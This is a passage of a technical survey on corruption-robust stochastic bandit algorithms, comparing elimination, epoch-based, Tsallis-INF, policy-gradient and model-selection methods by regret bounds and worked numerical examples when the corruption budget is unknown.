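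The experiment supports the algorithm's design more than its bound. Taken literally, the theorem covers only budgets up to √T/(m₀·log T), which is well below 1 for these values, and Bogunovic and colleagues changed some details of the algorithm to make it practical. The quadratic term, 150² = 22,500, is also more than half the number of rounds. The attacks were heuristic, so a stronger adversary might have done more damage to any of the algorithms. Bogunovic and colleagues take the similar averages as a sign that algorithms that perform better at realistic horizons may exist. They did not test a fixed guess, so the simulation cannot show whether dropping the halving would also have lowered the regret in practice.

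## How can a finite-armed learner manage without knowing the budget?

If the adversary is committed, a learner with K separate arms can do about as well on average without knowing the corruption budget C as with it. The learner must choose its arms at random, because a committed adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices and is then as strong as an action-observing adversary. The adversary in this section is committed unless stated otherwise.

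### Random choice dilutes corruption

Suppose the adversary lowers one ad's reward by 0.1 in each of N = 10,000 rounds, which uses C = 1,000 of its budget. A learner that shows this ad with probability 1% shows it about 100 times and observes about 10 units of corruption. In general, a learner that plays an arm with probability p observes about pC of the corruption over about pN plays, so the arm's observed average reward shifts by about pC/(pN) = C/N. The shift doesn't depend on p, so in this example it is about 0.1 however rarely the learner shows the ad. An action-observing adversary could cause the same shift with a budget of about 10.

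Rare tests of an arm are therefore no easier to corrupt than frequent ones, as long as the tests are random and spread over many rounds. So a learner can keep checking an arm that looks bad without losing much reward.

Lykouris and colleagues consider a procedure that the learner runs with probability 1/C in each round. The total corruption in the rounds when it runs can exceed its average, but rarely by much. With probability 1 − δ, the total is at most ln(1/δ) + 3 while the procedure is comparing the arms. For δ of one in a million, this bound is about 17, whether C is 1,000 or 100,000.

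### A race between fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues first use dilution for a learner that knows the corruption budget C. The learner runs two copies of an elimination algorithm, choosing the slow copy with probability 1/C in each round and the fast copy otherwise. The fast copy finds the best arm quickly if the data are clean. The slow copy is exposed to almost no corruption, so its eliminations are reliable, and whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy drops that arm too.

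If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂T copies, called layers, so that at least one of them is slow enough. In each round:

1. The learner draws layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and gives the small remaining probability to layer 1.
2. Within that layer, it plays the surviving arm with the fewest plays and updates that layer's averages only.
3. It drops an arm from the layer if the arm's average trails another by more than their combined margins. The margin after n plays is √(log/n) + log/n, where "log" is a logarithm of KT/δ. It has the same form as SE-WR's margin, with a logarithm in place of C.
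4. If it drops an arm from layer ℓ, it also drops that arm from all faster layers.

If the drawn layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has some.

In the example of the two ads with click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, a million visitors and C = 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128 and receives less than one unit of corruption on average. Ignoring constants, it needs log T/Δ² ≈ 1,400 showings of each ad to drop the worse one, which takes about 350,000 rounds. If the adversary has caused the faster layers to drop the better ad, which it may have done, the learner loses about 35,000 clicks before layer 7 corrects the mistake. If C = 1,000, the first reliable layer is the tenth, which would need 2.8 million rounds, more than the million available.

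The delay is proportional to C, so C multiplies the usual regret. The bound is of order

Σ (KC·log T + log T)·log T/Δ,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The factor K comes from the way the layers interact. While the reliable layer rotates through all K arms, the faster layers may play the same bad arm every time.

### BARBAR: every arm gets another chance

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product of C and 1/Δ with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm for good. It works in epochs, numbered m = 1, 2, …, and keeps an estimate of each arm's gap, which starts at 1. In each epoch:

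1. The learner plans n = L/(estimated gap)² plays of each arm, where L is a constant times a logarithm.
2. The epoch length N is the sum of these plans. In each round, the learner draws an arm with probability n/N.
3. At the end, the learner computes each arm's average from this epoch alone.
4. The new estimate of an arm's gap is the highest average, after a small safety deduction, minus the arm's own average. If this is below 2^(−m), the estimate is 2^(−m).

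So an arm that looks bad still gets at least L plays in every epoch, and the rewards from those plays are as hard to corrupt as any others.

Suppose that the adversary spends C in an epoch of length N. By dilution, each average shifts by order C/N, so an arm that wrongly looks good afterwards has a true gap of at most order C/N. The learner plays it at most about 4N times in the next epoch, which costs order C. The effect on the gap estimates then shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while the maximum number of plays grows by a factor of 4, so the extra regret halves each time and the total stays of order C for each arm. Over K arms this gives KC, and the full bound is of order

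KC + Σ log²T/Δ.

The second logarithm appears because the learner discards old data. There are up to log₂T epochs, and in each one the learner needs order log T/Δ² new plays of every inferior arm.

Under this bound, regret stays at the clean rate √(KT) for corruption up to √(T/K), but an adversary that observes the learner's actions could make the learner fail with a budget of about that order.

Gupta and colleagues chose BARBAR's constants to suit the proof. In the two-ad example with δ = 1/T, L is about 20,000, and the first three epochs last about 840,000 rounds in total. The estimated gaps in those epochs are at their minimum values, so BARBAR shows the two ads equally often for the whole million rounds and loses about 50,000 clicks. A practical version needs much smaller constants.

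### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR actually incurs the factor K in its bound. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The adversary picks one fairly long epoch and reports zero for the good arm in every round, so the budget C it uses equals the epoch's length. All the arms then look equally good, and the learner plans the maximum number of plays for each. This makes the next epoch about 4K times as long as the corrupted one instead of 4 times. The learner spends nearly all of it on worthless arms, so its regret is on the order of KC.

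*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) prevents this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Its algorithm, BARBAT, makes every epoch as long as BARBAR's longest possible one, about K·L·4^(m−1) rounds, and gives any rounds not already allotted to the arm with the highest average reward in the previous epoch. The adversary now needs K times the budget to hide the best arm for a whole epoch, which cancels the factor of K in the regret from corruption.

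The leftover plays can add regret if the apparent leader is an inferior arm. This can easily happen in early epochs, and it adds a term of order K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. The term does not grow with T. In later epochs this is very unlikely on clean data, because BARBAT lowers its allowed failure probability as the epochs get longer. BARBAT's total regret is of order C + Σ log²T/Δ, plus the early term, and the algorithm does not require T as an input.

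Hu and Chen present this as the solution to an open problem posed by Gupta and colleagues. But Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, credit two 2021 papers with reducing KC to C by modifying BARBAR. One of them, which introduced CBARBAR, already had the rate C + Σ log²T/Δ. BARBAT's fixed schedule also helps when V learners run it in parallel and share their totals after each epoch, because the corruption term for each falls to C/V. A platform that can update its algorithm only M times can use it too, although the corruption term then rises to C·T^(1/(M+3)) and the clean term grows by a larger power of T.

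### Tsallis-INF: sampling without epochs

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed both the factor K and the second logarithm with an algorithm from the same family as Exp3, which is designed for rewards that an adversary picks freely. The algorithm has no layers, epochs or eliminations.

The algorithm works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After each round, it divides the loss of the chosen arm by the probability of choosing it, and adds the result to that arm's estimated total loss. The other totals stay the same. Since the learner sees an arm's loss with probability p and then counts it 1/p times, the totals are correct on average. The next probabilities maximize

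−(average estimated total loss) + 2√t · Σ √p,

where the average is weighted by the probabilities p. The first part favours the arm with the lowest total, and the second, the regularizer, spreads the probability over all the arms. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the solution is

p = t/(estimated total loss − x)²,

with the number x chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

After t rounds on clean data, an arm with gap Δ has a total loss about Δt higher than the best arm's. If the best arm has probability close to 1, its total exceeds x by about √t, so the inferior arm's probability is about 1/(1 + Δ√t)². For a gap of 0.1, this is 0.8% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. For large t, the probability is close to 1/(Δ²t), so over T rounds the learner plays the inferior arm on the order of log T/Δ² times, as usual. Zimmert and Seldin show that this result depends on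 the square root in the regularizer. With any other power, the learner would have to know the gaps to tune the regularizer for the best rate on clean data.

On average, the estimated totals don't amplify corruption, because the learner sees an arm's corrupted reward only with probability p and then divides it by p. The adversary can therefore change the difference between two totals by at most 2C. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the better arm's lead of Δt exceeds 2C after about 20,000 rounds. A learner that played the worse arm until then would lose 2,000 in reward.

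This calculation is only about averages. Dividing by a small probability makes the totals so noisy that the standard deviation of the difference is as large as the difference itself, so the proof cannot rely on the totals being accurate.

### Why the algorithm does not need C

Zimmert and Seldin instead bound the regret using an inequality that contains the regret itself, which they call a self-bounding constraint. Let R be the expected regret on the corrupted rewards. The argument below omits lower-order terms.

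1. For any rewards at all, R is at most the sum of √(p/t) over all rounds and inferior arms, where p is the probability of the arm in that round. This is small if the learner rarely plays inferior arms.
2. R is at least the sum of Δ·p over the same rounds and arms, minus 2C. Without corruption, regret is exactly this sum, and corruption changes regret by at most 2C.
3. For any number λ between 0 and 1, R = (1 + λ)R − λR. Applying the upper bound to the first part and the lower bound to the second shows that R is at most the sum of 2√(p/t) − λΔp, plus 2λC.
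4. Whatever p is, 2√(p/t) − λΔp is at most 1/(λΔt). Adding this up over the rounds gives R ≤ S/λ + 2λC, where S = Σ log T/Δ is the order of the clean regret.

If 2C is at most S, the best choice is λ = 1, which gives R ≤ S + 2C. If 2C is larger than S, the best choice is λ = √(S/(2C)), which gives R ≤ 2√(2CS). The regret on corrupted rewards is therefore at most of order S + √(CS).

The best λ depends on C, but λ is chosen only in the proof, so the learner runs the same algorithm for every C. In CW-OFUL and SE-WR, by contrast, the guessed budget changes what the learner does.

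In the two-ad example with C = 1,000, S is about 138 and 2√(2CS) is about 1,050. Including all the paper's constants and lower-order terms, the bound is about 2,000 on the corrupted rewards, and so about 4,000 on the true rewards.

The argument works only if there is a single best arm. An arm that ties with the best has a gap of 0, so step 2 doesn't limit how often the learner plays it, and the upper bound in step 1 can leave out only one arm. Zimmert and Seldin saw no harm from ties in their experiments and suspected that the condition was unnecessary. Shinji Ito later confirmed this by proving similar bounds that allow several best arms.

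For any C, the algorithm's regret on the corrupted rewards is also at most 2√(KT) + 10K·log T + 16. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, derive both kinds of bound from one optimization problem. They replace the log T in √(CS) with a logarithm that shrinks as C grows. In the two-ad example, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 2.3 at C = 10,000, and the bound stops growing at C = 100,000, where it reaches order √(KT).

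### Is the cost of corruption √C or C?

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved that square-root dependence on C is the best possible for regret on corrupted losses. His main result is for the expert problem, in which the learner sees the losses of all N actions in every round. Two known types of algorithm have regret of order log N/Δ + √(C·log N/Δ) in this setting, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor until the bound reaches the worst-case rate √(T·log N). For bandits, his lower bound is of order N/Δ + √(CN/Δ), again up to the worst-case rate, and Tsallis-INF matches it except for factors of log T.

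When regret is measured on true rewards, however, the extra regret from corruption is linear in C, even for a learner that knows C. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An adversary that swaps the rewards with probability 1/2 in each of the first 2C rounds uses about C of its budget. The learner has to guess which arm is better during those rounds, so it can lose about C.

The two rates are compatible, as Ito's attack shows. The adversary shrinks the gap during the first C/Δ rounds. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, it lowers the best arm's reward so that the gap looks like 0.032 for 10,000 rounds, using about 680 of the budget. Finding the best of ten arms at that gap takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, so the learner plays inferior arms for much of that time. Each such play adds 0.032 to the regret on the corrupted rewards and 0.1 to the regret on the true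 ones. Up to constants, the regret is therefore 316, or √(CN/Δ), on the corrupted rewards and 1,000, or C, on the true ones.

A regret bound of S + √(CS) on the corrupted rewards implies one of order S + C on the true rewards, since √(CS) is at most (C + S)/2 and the two regrets differ by at most 2C. The reverse does not hold, so the square-root bound is stronger. The rate linear in C is still the relevant one for applications such as click fraud, where regret should be measured on the true rewards.

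### A policy-gradient method and its experiments

Tsallis-INF solves a small optimization problem in every round. Liu, Wang and Fang wanted a simpler algorithm that also avoids the second logarithm, so they analysed SAMBA, a policy-gradient method that Walton and Denisov had designed for clean data. SAMBA stores only the probability of playing each arm. The arm with the highest probability is called the leader, and α is a fixed step size.

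- If the learner plays the leader and receives reward r, every other arm's probability p falls by α·p²·r divided by the leader's probability.
- If the learner plays another arm with probability p, that probability rises by α·p·r.
- The leader gets whatever probability is left.

Under SAMBA, the probability p of playing an arm whose reward is Δ below the leader's falls on average by αΔp² per round. It therefore shrinks like 1/(αΔt), and the number of times the arm is played grows like log T. BARBAR and its successors need order log T plays of each arm in every epoch to get accurate averages, while SAMBA makes small corrections continually. After a corruption of size c, SAMBA needs on the order of c/Δ rounds to recover.

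Liu, Wang and Fang give the regret as order K·log T/Δ + C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and call it asymptotically optimal. This is true for the dependence on T and C, but the lower bound for corruption is C, so at a gap of 0.1 the corruption term could be ten times too large. The learner doesn't need to know C, but it does need a lower bound on the gap, because the step size α must be below Δ/(μ⋆ − Δ), where μ⋆ is the best arm's mean. The rate treats α as a constant. The explicit clean bound is K·log T/(αΔ), which grows like 1/Δ² when gaps are small because α has to shrink with the gap.

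The table compares the algorithms over a million rounds with ten ads, one of which has a click probability 0.1 higher than the others. The figures ignore constants and, for BARBAT, the early term. Always showing an inferior ad would lose 100,000 clicks.

| Algorithm | Order of regret on true rewards | C = 0 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered race | Σ (KC·log T + log T)·log T/Δ | 17,000 | no guarantee |
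| BARBAR | KC + Σ log²T/Δ | 17,000 | 27,000 |
| BARBAT | C + Σ log²T/Δ | 17,000 | 18,000 |
| SAMBA | C/Δ + K·log T/Δ | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| Tsallis-INF | C + Σ log T/Δ | 1,200 | 2,200 |

The ranking was different in simulations by Liu, Wang and Fang, where SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, although its advantage shrank as C grew. They used nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9, 100,000 rounds, budgets up to 5,000 and a step size of 0.05. The corruption came at the start, in every other early round, in a block a quarter of the way through, or at random among the first 10,000 rounds.

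They also varied the number of arms, with a budget of 3,000 that the adversary spent in the middle of the run. With 6 arms, the average regret was about 630 for SAMBA, 2,000 for BARBAR, 4,200 for CBARBAR and 2,000 for an online mirror descent method, the family that includes Tsallis-INF. With 30 arms, the figures were about 3,500, 10,700, 14,600 and 10,200, in the same order. CBARBAR's bound is better than BARBAR's because it lacks the factor K, but its regret was higher than BARBAR's for five of the six numbers of arms tested.

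These results are better evidence about constants than about worst-case robustness, because the corruption followed a fixed schedule and did not react to the learner. An adversary that targeted each algorithm's weak point, such as the epoch lengths in BARBAR, could change the ranking.

A run took about 2 seconds with SAMBA, less than 1 second with BARBAR and almost 29 minutes with mirror descent. Hu and Chen also describe methods of this family as computationally demanding. But Zimmert and Seldin compute Tsallis-INF's probabilities with a few steps of Newton's method, starting from the previous round's value of x. With nine arms, this takes little arithmetic per round, so the 29 minutes probably reflect a slow general-purpose solver.

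Zimmert and Seldin's own experiments were more favourable to their algorithm, Tsallis-INF. On clean data with mean losses near 0.5, it did much better than UCB and Exp3 and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. When the gaps stayed fixed but the general level of the losses changed over time, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

### What remains of the price

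A learner that knows C can dilute the corruption directly. Gupta and colleagues describe an elimination algorithm that keeps every epoch longer than C by a constant factor, filling the extra rounds with plays of the leading arm. Corruption then cannot shift any average by much, and regret is of order C + Σ 1/Δ up to logarithms. Tsallis-INF achieves the same order without knowing C. Not knowing the budget therefore increases expected regret by at most constant and logarithmic factors, though high-probability guarantees need a separate analysis.

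Measured on the true rewards, Tsallis-INF has regret of at most 2√(KT) + 2C plus lower-order terms, whatever the gaps are. Even a learner that knows C must have regret of about C on some instance, so when C is well above √(KT), not knowing it increases worst-case regret by at most about a factor of two.

None of this holds against an adversary that sees the chosen arm. With two arms, a gap of 1/8 and a million rounds, Tsallis-INF's clean regret is at most about 950. By the argument with two identical-looking instances, such an adversary with a budget of 3,800 can raise the algorithm's average regret to at least 60,000. A committed adversary with the same budget can raise it to at most about 11,000.

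## Can a learner run several guesses of the budget and keep the best?

A learner can do this against a committed adversary, using a technique called model selection. It runs several copies of a known-budget algorithm, each with its own guess of the corruption budget C. In each round, a master algorithm picks one copy, and that copy picks the arm. The resulting regret is of order √T + C. Against an action-observing adversary, the same method gives much weaker bounds, and a single fixed guess does at least as well.

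The guesses usually double from 1 up to T, with one copy of the algorithm for each guess. For a million rounds, this takes about 20 copies. One guess is at least C and less than 2C, so the copy that uses it has a corruption term at most twice as large as necessary. The right copy is hard to find because the learner sees only the reward of the copy it runs in each round.

### Why comparing average rewards is not enough

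The obvious choice of master is an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats the copies as arms. *Rate-adaptive model selection over a collection of black-box contextual bandit algorithms* (2020) identifies data starvation as the main flaw of this approach. An ordinary arm has a fixed mean reward, but a copy earns more as it learns. If a copy starts badly, the master runs it less, so it learns more slowly.

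*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) quantifies how regret grows when a base algorithm runs in only some of the rounds. Let U(T) be the algorithm's regret over T rounds when it runs alone. If the master runs it with probability p in each round, it gets data from about pT rounds, and following its advice in all T rounds would give regret of about U(pT)/p. For U(T) = √T this is √(T/p), so following the advice of a copy that runs in 1% of the rounds would give ten times the regret of following one that runs in all of them.

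A copy with a wrong guess can also look good for a while. Suppose two ads have click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and a committed adversary uses 20,000 of corruption to make the better ad look like 0.3 during the first 100,000 rounds. The master runs two copies of SE-WR equally often, one with a guess of 100 and one with a guess of 30,000. The low-guess copy drops the better ad around round 60,000, after showing each ad about 15,000 times. From then until the attack ends, it records a click rate of 0.4, while the high-guess copy, which still alternates between the ads, records 0.35. A master that compared these averages would wrongly discard the high-guess copy. After round 100,000, the high-guess copy's click rate rises to 0.45, while the low-guess copy's stays at 0.4.

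### COBE: fewer rounds for higher guesses

Wei and colleagues solve both problems for the committed adversary with an algorithm called COBE. It accepts any base algorithm that takes a corruption level θ as an input and has, with high probability, regret of at most

√(β₁t) + β₂θ + β₃

after any number of rounds t in which it has met at most θ of corruption. The constants depend on the problem. Up to logarithms, β₁ and β₂ are both about K for separate arms, and about d² and d for CW-OFUL.

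Copy i is run with the guess that C is at most 2^i. The master runs the copy with the lowest remaining guess, k, in about half of the rounds, copy k+1 in a quarter, copy k+2 in an eighth, and so on. A committed adversary cannot tell which copy will run, so a copy with probability αᵢ is exposed to only about αᵢC of the corruption. Its input can therefore be about αᵢ·2^i instead of 2^i. Doubling the guess halves the probability, so this product is about 2^(k−1) for every copy. All copies run with nearly the same input and differ mainly in how often they play. The layered race of Lykouris and colleagues dilutes corruption in the same way, but it works on individual arms, while COBE requires no information about the base algorithm beyond its regret bound.

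Equal inputs also mean that no copy causes much more regret than the others. This is called regret balancing. If all the guesses are high enough, the total regret is at most about the regret of running the best copy alone multiplied by the number of copies, which is logarithmic.

The master then has to detect guesses that are too low. Let Sᵢ be the total reward it has seen from copy i, Nᵢ the number of rounds copy i has played, and Rᵢ the base algorithm's regret bound for Nᵢ rounds with that copy's input θᵢ. Dividing by αᵢ estimates what a copy would have earned by playing in every round. The master stops if, for some pair of copies with i below j,

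(Sᵢ + Rᵢ)/αᵢ < Sⱼ/αⱼ − 8·(√(t·ℓ/αⱼ) + (ℓ + θⱼ)/αⱼ), where ℓ = log(T/δ).

The left side is the most the best arm could have earned if copy i's guess were right. The right side is what copy j appears to have earned, minus an allowance for noise and corruption. If every remaining guess is at least C, the inequality never holds, with high probability. If it holds, the lowest guess must be too low, so the learner discards copy k and restarts the others.

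The test limits the regret even before it triggers. Some copy always has a high enough guess, and its scaled reward stays close to that of the best arm. Until the test triggers, no copy with a lower guess can be far behind that copy.

COBE's first guess is about √T (√(β₁T)/β₂ plus smaller terms), because the learner accepts regret of order √T anyway. With a million rounds and all the β constants set to 1, the guesses run from 1,024 to about a million. If C = 10,000, the lowest adequate guess is 16,384, and that copy plays in 1 of every 32 rounds, or about 31,000 rounds. Its input budget is about 16,384/32 = 512, so its regret while playing is at most about 177 + 512. Multiplying by 32 gives about 22,000, compared with √T + C = 11,000 when the budget is known.

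If the guesses started at 1, the same copy would play in only about 30 of the million rounds, and the term √(T/α) would be about 180,000 instead of 5,700. Starting at √T makes this term about √(√T·C), the geometric mean of √T and C, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. Total regret is therefore of order √T + C for every C, with high probability.

This rate is a poor guide to a run of a million rounds. Each input also needs an allowance of 21·ℓ, about 580 for δ = 1/T, in case a copy receives more than its share of corruption. With the paper's constants, the margin in the test for the second most frequent copy is then about 124,000 clicks at the end of the run. The better ad in the example earns only 100,000 more clicks than the worse one over the run, so the test would almost never trigger. With a hundred million rounds, the margin is about 1.3 million clicks and the difference between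 the ads is 10 million.

### G-COBE: regret below √T when the gap is large

COBE's regret is of order √T even when the best arm is easy to find. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no master can guarantee regret below order √T, even if one of its base algorithms has regret of order log T. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) shows that this limit also applies when the base algorithms are simple stochastic bandit algorithms, unless their guarantees hold throughout the run and not just at the end.

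Wei and colleagues get around the limit with a second algorithm, G-COBE, which uses the copies only to find a candidate for the best arm. It works in stages, each starting from a lowest guess of 2^k.

1. The learner runs COBE's sampling and testing procedure for about 4^k rounds, up to constants, so that √(number of rounds) is about 2^k. The base algorithm must have a gap-dependent bound. If the test never triggers, the learner takes the arm that copy k played most as its candidate. Once 2^k is larger than a multiple of 1/Δ + C, copy k plays the best arm more than half the time, so the candidate is correct.
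2. The learner plays the candidate in most rounds, and with a small probability it runs a separate COBE on all the other arms. It keeps an estimate of how far the candidate is ahead and starts a new epoch whenever the rewards contradict that estimate.

In the second step, each epoch is at least twice as long as the one before, and the probability of testing the other arms falls in proportion. Each epoch therefore contains on the order of 1/Δ² tests regardless of its length, and these add about 1/Δ regret per epoch. There are at most on the order of log²T epochs, so checking the candidate until the end of the run adds regret of order 1/Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

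If the estimated lead becomes too small, the learner returns to the first step with k+1. This can happen only while 2^k is below the order of 1/Δ + C. Each failed stage costs about 2^k plus the corruption in that stage, so all of them together cost order 1/Δ + C. If 2^k reaches the order of √T, the learner runs plain COBE for the remaining rounds. The total regret is of order

min(1/Δ, √T) + C.

For a gap of 0.1, C = 50 and a million rounds, this bound is 60 without constants, compared with 1,050 for COBE. The constants are again very large, with a factor of more than ten million in front of 1/Δ even if the base algorithm's constants are all 1. So at this gap, it takes more than a billion rounds for the bound to fall below the loss from always playing the worse arm. G-COBE also requires a unique best arm, with Δ measured to the second best, and the adversary must not control how the set of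 arms changes.

For K separate arms, Tsallis-INF has the same kind of rate on average and is much simpler. G-COBE and COBE matter more for problems where no such algorithm was known.

### Linear bandits and Markov decision processes

COBE passes the base algorithm's rate on, so a new problem needs only a suitable known-budget algorithm. Wei and colleagues give these rates, with factors other than T, C and Δ left out:

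| Problem | Base algorithm | Regret without knowing C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, fixed arms | Robust Phased Elimination | min(1/Δ, √T) + C |
| Linear bandit, changing arms | OFUL with a wider confidence set | √T + Cᵣ |
| Linear bandit, changing arms | VOFUL (computationally inefficient) | √T + C |
| Markov decision process, finitely many states | UCBVI | min(1/Δ, √T) + C |

Cᵣ is √(T·Σcₜ²), where cₜ is the corruption in round t, and it lies between C and √(CT). If the adversary changes a thousand rewards by 1 each during a million rounds, C is 1,000 but Cᵣ is about 31,600. If it spreads the same budget evenly over all rounds, both are 1,000. The OFUL version therefore handles small, steady errors well but concentrated ones poorly, consistent with the one-dimensional example, where a burst of early corruption misleads OFUL. Wei and colleagues left open the problem of finding an efficient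 algorithm with the better rate. CW-OFUL, which He and colleagues published a year later, is efficient and has a bound of the form COBE requires, so it could replace VOFUL.

In each episode of a Markov decision process, the learner takes a sequence of actions that affect both the rewards and the next states, and the adversary may falsify either. Earlier algorithms that did not know C had regret bounds of order √T + C² or worse over T episodes, or bounds in which C multiplied a power of T. G-COBE, combined with UCBVI (a version of UCB for Markov decision processes), gave the first bound of the form √T + C in this setting.

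### What changes when the adversary sees the action

COBE's analysis relies on a lemma that bounds the corruption copy i encounters by 1.25·αᵢC plus a logarithmic term. The proof assumes that each round's corruption is fixed before the master draws a copy. An action-observing adversary can violate this assumption because it sees the chosen arm first, which often reveals the copy that chose it. It can then use its budget only when a particular copy plays.

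In the example with C = 10,000, the copy with the guess of 16,384 plays about 31,000 rounds. Its input, the amount of corruption it is set to tolerate, is about 1,200, including the logarithmic allowance. The adversary can direct 10,000 of corruption at that copy, eight times its input. Copies with higher guesses have the same input and play less often. Only five copies with adequate guesses play more than 1,200 rounds, the minimum for a meaningful guarantee. The adversary can exceed the inputs of all five with about 6,000 of corruption, which is within its budget. The master is then comparing copies that have no usable guarantees.

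Giving each copy its whole guess as the input would restore the guarantees but raise the clean regret. With a million rounds, the copies' regret bounds on clean data add up to about 62,000, versus about 8,000 with diluted inputs. In general, the clean regret becomes of order T^(3/4). Whichever inputs the copies get, the tradeoff between clean regret and robustness rules out √T + C against this adversary, and Wei and colleagues note that the C² term is unavoidable there.

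### CORRAL and EXP3.P as masters

Other masters keep every copy running often enough to learn, rather than relying on dilution, and accept higher regret from a copy they rarely choose. Suppose the right copy has regret c·√T when it runs alone, where c depends on the unknown C. If the master chooses it with probability p, its regret rises to about c·√(T/p).

EXP3.P, a version of Exp3, gives each copy at least a fixed probability p in every round. Running the wrong copies at this rate adds about pT regret, and the right copy adds at most c·√(T/p). Since the learner does not know c, it cannot choose p to balance these terms exactly. If it sets p = T^(−1/3), which is 1% for a million rounds, the first term is T^(2/3) and the second is c·T^(2/3).

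CORRAL, from *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) by Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, starts with equal probabilities and shifts them gradually. Whenever a copy's probability falls below about half of its previous low, CORRAL multiplies that copy's learning rate by e^(1/ln T), or about 1.075 for a million rounds, so the copy can recover quickly if it starts to do well. In the analysis, this increase offsets the copy's regret by an amount proportional to 1/(ηp), where η is the initial learning rate. The copy's regret grows only like c·√(T/p), so it can exceed the offset by at most about η·c²·T. The master's regret is about 1/η + ηT. If the learner knew c, it would set η to 1/(c√T) and have regret of order c√T. Without c, it sets η to 1/√T and has regret of order c²√T.

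*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) also points out that, when CORRAL is used for corruption, getting the good bound requires setting the learning rate from the regret of the best copy, which depends on C.

The original CORRAL divides each base algorithm's rewards by the probability of selecting it, so the base algorithm's analysis has to be redone. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this with a wrapper. When the master selects a copy, the copy plays its current choice and learns from the true observation. It then plays a second round with a randomly chosen earlier version of its policy. The expected loss in that round is the average loss so far, which falls steadily, so the master can compare copies fairly.

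Wang and colleagues apply both masters to K separate arms and an action-observing adversary. Their base algorithm is a version of SE-WR that stops eliminating arms after T/K plays of each and has regret of order √(KCT), up to logarithms. This is a worse bound than √(KT) + KC, but it makes a better base. The theorem requires a bound of the form c·√T, and the additive bound takes that form only after being weakened to C√(KT). With c = √(KC), the results are

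- √(KC)·T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, and
- KC·√T with CORRAL.

(Wang and colleagues' theorem swaps the two masters' rates, but the order here follows from the rates in Pacchiano and colleagues' paper.) Both bounds have the smallest power of C that the lower bound for multiplicative formulas allows.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove their theorem for random rewards, but here the adversary can also falsify the rewards the master uses to compare copies. If the master is EXP3.P, the adversary can shift a copy's estimated total by up to C/p = C·T^(1/3). This is less than √C·T^(2/3) when C is below T^(2/3), so the rate should still hold.

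A learner can do better with one guess than with several. For two arms and a million rounds, the table compares the bounds, without constants and logarithms, with those of SE-WR using its usual stopping rule and a fixed guess. The guesses are √(T/K) ≈ 707 and T^(2/3)/K = 5,000.

| Corruption C | CORRAL | EXP3.P | Fixed guess of 707 | Fixed guess of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 2,800 | 11,000 |
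| 100 | 200,000 | 141,000 | 2,800 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 447,000 | no guarantee | 11,000 |

CORRAL's guarantee stops being useful at C = (√T)/K, or 500, and EXP3.P's at T^(2/3)/K. A fixed guess set to either level has regret of the same order as that master's clean regret for every C up to the guess. Wang and colleagues compare the two masters with their phased algorithm PE-WR, whose quadratic bound is the smallest of the three when C is below about T^(4/9), or 460. Above that, EXP3.P's bound is the smallest. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best for every C, but they do not include a fixed guess in the comparison. Masters may still do better than their bounds in practice, since they can move away from a failing copy.

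### Lipschitz bandits

In 2023, Kang, Hsieh and Lee used a master for an unknown budget in a Lipschitz bandit, where the arms form a continuous range, such as all possible prices, and nearby arms have similar mean rewards. Wang and colleagues translate the resulting bounds to K separate arms as C^(1/(K+2))·T^((K+2)/(K+3)) and C^(1/(K+1))·T^((K+1)/(K+2)).

With ten arms, a million rounds and C = 1, these are about 345,000 and 316,000, while the EXP3.P bound above is about 32,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the base algorithms, whose regret in a Lipschitz bandit grows faster with T. In return, the regret depends much less on C, and for those powers of T this dependence is again the smallest consistent with the lower bound. Kang and colleagues' master algorithm therefore has the same tradeoff, but with higher clean regret.

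### Limits that apply to any master

The squared constant in CORRAL's bound is not an accident of the analysis. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, consider base algorithms that search increasingly large sets of strategies. An algorithm whose set has complexity m has regret √(mT). The learner would like to have this regret for the smallest set that contains the best strategy, without knowing which set that is. They prove that it cannot. Up to logarithms and the number of arms and sets, the best it can guarantee is

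max(s, m/s)·√T,

where the learner fixes the number s in advance. With s = 1, the complexity multiplies √T directly, as in CORRAL's bound. A larger s lowers the cost of complex sets and raises the cost of simple ones.

In the corruption problem, KC takes the place of m. If the base algorithms met the conditions of Marinov and Zimmert's upper bound, choosing s = T^(1/6) would give a regret bound of max(T^(2/3), KC·T^(1/3)). This is never worse than EXP3.P's bound in the range where that bound is useful. The two bounds have the same clean regret and stop being useful at the same corruption level. A fixed guess of T^(2/3)/K would still be better for corruption levels between zero and that level.

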